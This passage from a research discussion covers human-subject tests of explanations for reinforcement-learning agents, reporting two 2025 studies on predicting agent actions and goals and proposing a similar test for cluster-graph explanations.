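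The most direct test with people is whether a description helps them predict what the agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an episode, predicted the next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with explanations from the paper's method than with no explanation or two simpler kinds, and about as accurate as with explanations by human experts. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests training several agents with different rewards and asking people to work out which goal each agent has.

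The same design would work for clusters, which neither paper tested. One group of participants could study a captioned graph of an agent's clusters, while another group studies a graph made from equal blocks of time. Both groups would then predict the agent's next moves in episodes that neither graph included.
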